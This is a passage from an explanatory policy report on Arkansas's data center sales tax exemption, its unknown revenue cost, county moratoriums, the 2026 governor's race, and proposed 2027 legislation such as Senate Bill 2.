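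Supporters can point out that Arkansas treats factories much the same way. It exempts manufacturing machinery and taxes electricity used directly in manufacturing at only 0.625%, according to the Arkansas Department of Finance and Administration's *Biennial Report on State Tax Exemptions, Discounts, Credits, and Deductions* (2025). A factory with Google's electricity bill would owe the state about $1.6 million a year in tax on that electricity, so it would get most of the same discount.

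The department valued the exemption for all manufacturing machinery in the state at $137.1 million for the 2025 fiscal year. A single data center company would get a tax exemption that large if it bought $2.1 billion of computers in a year. A factory with machinery worth that much would normally employ far more people than a data center.

### What the exemption costs

No official public figure exists for what the data center exemption costs. The Arkansas Department of Finance and Administration's January 2025 report lists 128 sales tax exemptions, credits and refunds, but has no line for data centers. The exemption had been in force for 15 months by then, though perhaps no company had used it much. The report comes out every two years, so the next one should appear in January 2027, about when the legislature convenes.

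The department should be able to produce an estimate this time because Act 548 put it in charge of applications and yearly compliance reports, which used to go to the Economic Development Commission. The commission still does the cost-benefit analysis. The commission is part of the Department of Commerce, which included the 2025 expansion in its legislative package and recruits the companies that benefit. Publishing each analysis would let outsiders check whether the commission's interest in attracting a project had affected its numbers.

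Even a good estimate would not show how much Arkansas could collect by ending the exemption. The finance department warns in its report that companies may change their behavior when an exemption ends. Supporters of the exemption make the same point as their main argument. If Google would otherwise have built in another state, Arkansas gave up no tax revenue by exempting the company's computers.

### Whether the projects would go elsewhere

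Gov. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican, said in October 2025 that new tax credits had helped attract Google to Arkansas. Platt attributes those credits to the Generating Arkansas Jobs Act, but that act covers how utilities pay for power plants, so Sanders may have meant the sales tax exemption. The Arkansas Senate's *Legislature Approves Package of Economic Development Bills* reported that industry recruiters thought the 2025 session might be the most significant in 25 years. Sanders and the recruiters know what companies ask for, but they also have an interest in crediting their own incentives.

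The lower investment threshold probably didn't attract the current projects. All those with published costs are worth at least $1 billion, twice the old minimum of $500 million. If the exemption mattered to them, the 2023 version may have been enough, perhaps together with the 2025 rules on contractors' pay and additional equipment.

Whether the exemption raises state revenue depends on how likely a company is to come without it and how much other state tax the project would bring in. Suppose a company would buy $1 billion of equipment and bring in $10 million of other state tax. With the exemption, the state gets $10 million. Without it, the state gets $75 million if the company still comes, including $65 million in tax on the equipment, and nothing if it doesn't. The exemption therefore raises more revenue on average only if the chance of the company coming anyway is below about 13%. If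 the other state tax were $65 million, that threshold would be 50%. This calculation leaves out wages and local tax payments, which are the main reasons a town like Clarksville wants a data center.

A company's alternatives also matter, and some states are becoming less generous. Arizona froze its sales tax exemption for data center operators through 2029, Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reported. Two of Arkansas's neighbors are considering something similar:

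- In Texas, Sen. Joan Huffman has filed a bill to repeal the state's data center exemptions, according to KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026).
- In Tennessee, a Nashville Democrat has proposed a three-year freeze and a requirement that the state report how much revenue it is losing, according to News From The States' *Nashville lawmaker proposes pause on data center tax exemptions* (2026).

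Neither proposal is law. If both passed, the threat to build across the state line would be less convincing, especially in West Memphis, across the Mississippi River from Tennessee. In September, *Data center tax breaks lose favor in state capitals* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported no sign that the push to reconsider these incentives was slowing.

Arkansas could adopt the Tennessee reporting requirement without touching the exemption. It would cost little and wouldn't give any company a reason to leave.

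### Love, Sanders and Shelby

The three candidates for governor in 2026 offered different answers to the local disputes.

On August 21, Sen. Fred Love, a Little Rock Democrat, proposed a resolution encouraging a halt to the "development and opening of data centers" until the state had written standards for them. The Arkansas Legislative Council, a committee of lawmakers that works between sessions, referred the proposal to the House and Senate insurance and commerce committees for a recommendation, Platt reported.

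The resolution was non-binding, so it could not have stopped a project even if the council had adopted it. But its proposed halt on "opening" data centers was broad enough to cover the buildings already going up in West Memphis and Clarksville, where the companies would have the strongest claim to finish. A binding version would need either an exemption for those buildings or a reason to leave nearly complete ones empty.

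Sanders has courted investment and declined to restrain data centers. Asked about the issue in August, spokesperson Sam Dubke said Sanders would keep working on clean water protection and "common sense solutions to lower costs for Arkansans." Dubke also said Sanders had helped "stop AI amnesty," referring to a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws. Opposing that proposal is a position on who should regulate AI, and it is compatible with wanting either strict state rules for data centers or none.

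Colt Shelby, the Libertarian, said in a June debate that he would support whatever local leaders wanted, whether recruiting data centers or pausing them. This is close to what Arkansas does now, since Sanders has not tried to stop the county moratoriums.

Sanders won a second term as governor on November 3, according to *Sarah Huckabee Sanders wins second term as Arkansas governor* (Grajeda, 2026). She received about 54% of the vote, Love 39% and Shelby just under 8%.

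Sanders's win makes a statewide pause less likely, but it is poor evidence of what voters think about data centers. Arkansas is heavily Republican, and voters had many other reasons to choose her. Republican justices of the peace in some counties adopted moratoriums, and on the day Sanders won, Pulaski County elected Wendell Griffen, who had campaigned on regulating data centers.

### What a statewide pause would do

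Two governors have used their own authority to pause data centers. In July, New York's Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an order pausing construction of large ones for up to a year (King, 2026, *Gov. Hochul orders a pause on data centers in New York*). In August, Greg Abbott of Texas effectively paused new centers until the state could audit their energy and water use (Weber, 2026, *Why is Texas Gov. Greg Abbott pausing permits*).

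The Texas approach is the more useful model for Arkansas. Independence County's justices worried about electricity and water, but they have no specialist staff to study them. A state can examine the whole grid and several river basins at once, and its findings would help every county. A pause tied to an audit also has a natural end point, the audit's completion, which Independence County's five-year moratorium lacks. Abbott is a Republican governing a state with a much larger data center industry, so Sanders could follow his example without adopting a Democrat's policy.

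The best argument against a statewide pause is that it would also bind places that want a data center. Clarksville's voters upheld the financing for their city's data center on December 1. A pause that covered later phases of that project would override a local decision to protect residents of other counties, most of whom can already ask their own quorum court to act.

Legislators elsewhere have hesitated too. By late July the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, had counted 54 local moratoriums nationwide and at least 15 states that had considered a statewide one, according to S&P Global (2026). Maryland's proposal stalled in a House committee in February, and a plan for a public registry of data centers' energy and water use also failed. But in May Maryland's governor signed a law requiring data centers to pay for their own energy upgrades. Arkansas could pass a similar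 law without a moratorium. This would give legal protection to ratepayers, who now depend on contracts whose main terms are confidential.

Arkansas legislators have begun to gather evidence. On September 15, their joint energy committee spent more than two hours on data centers. The agenda in Red Tape Recordings' *Energy* (2026) lists speakers from Google, Entergy, the West Memphis schools and three local utilities, but nobody from a county with a moratorium. Officials from those counties could have told the committee what information they lacked.

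### Bills for the 2027 session

Senate Bill 2, the main bill so far, would make utilities wait longer to charge customers for new power plants by repealing the Generating Arkansas Jobs Act. Ten senators filed it on November 16, the first day for filing. Eight are Republicans, including the lead sponsor, Clint Penzo of Springdale, and two are Democrats, according to *Hickey joins nine senators on bill to repeal Arkansas utility law* (Walsh, 2026). The bill needs 18 votes in the 35-seat Senate, eight more than its sponsors can provide, and it had no House sponsor when it was filed. If both chambers passed it, a veto might not stop it, because Arkansas legislators can override one with a simple majority.

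Senate Bill 2 would also restore the 8% limit on wholesale cooperatives' price increases that the 2025 act repealed. The bill has no emergency clause, so it would probably take effect in the summer of 2027, about 90 days after the session ends. Walsh notes that it does not settle what happens to the charges customers already pay. Entergy could presumably still recover the cost of its plants later, with interest, so repeal might lower electric bills for a few years and raise them afterward.

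The bill could slow data center development, because state officials promoted the 2025 act as a way to get power plants built for large new customers. It would not restrict data centers or change their tax exemption.

The repeal effort was still in the news on December 1, when Moore discussed it with the editor of the Arkansas Advocate (*Arkansas lawmakers file early bills on Medicaid, energy law repeal*, 2026). By then there had been no reports of a bill to limit local moratoriums, impose a statewide one or repeal the sales tax exemption. The session had not started, so legislators had plenty of time to file one.

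A bill to limit local moratoriums would have a precedent in the 2023 law that protected cryptocurrency mines. But legislators removed most of those protections the next year, after noise from the mines angered residents, and they may not want to pass a similar law. The sponsors would also have to persuade colleagues from counties where the quorum court had just voted unanimously for a pause.

### Whether local pauses just move projects to the next county

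Without a state rule, each county weighs the costs and benefits within its own borders. Developers' representatives say this moves projects elsewhere without stopping them. Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can lead companies to "shift projects to competing jurisdictions" with more predictable rules.

The claim is plausible in Arkansas because developers have plenty of other places to look. Five of the state's 75 counties had moratoriums in late August. A company that found Madison County or Russellville closed could try Clarksville, which is about 25 miles from Russellville and in Johnson County, which borders Madison County.

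But no project is known to have moved this way in Arkansas. All six large projects were publicly known before the first of these counties acted in June, so the moratoriums cannot explain why the companies chose those sites. Independence and Madison counties had no known project to drive away. The closest thing to evidence comes from Hill County, Texas, where the county judge said some of the less desirable projects left during the pause. He didn't say where they went, and some may not have been viable anywhere.

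How likely a company is to move depends on how far along its project is and how long the pause lasts. A developer still comparing sites loses little by dropping a county. One with a power contract for a particular site, like AVAIO, would lose much more by leaving and might wait out a six-month pause. Almost any developer would go elsewhere if the pause lasted five years.

If projects do move, a county that never wanted one has achieved its goal. Its residents avoid the noise and keep the land as it is, while the neighboring county gets the noise, the development and the tax payments. But Entergy's customers share electricity costs across county lines, so a moratorium could leave residents of the first county paying part of those costs while their county receives none of the local revenue.
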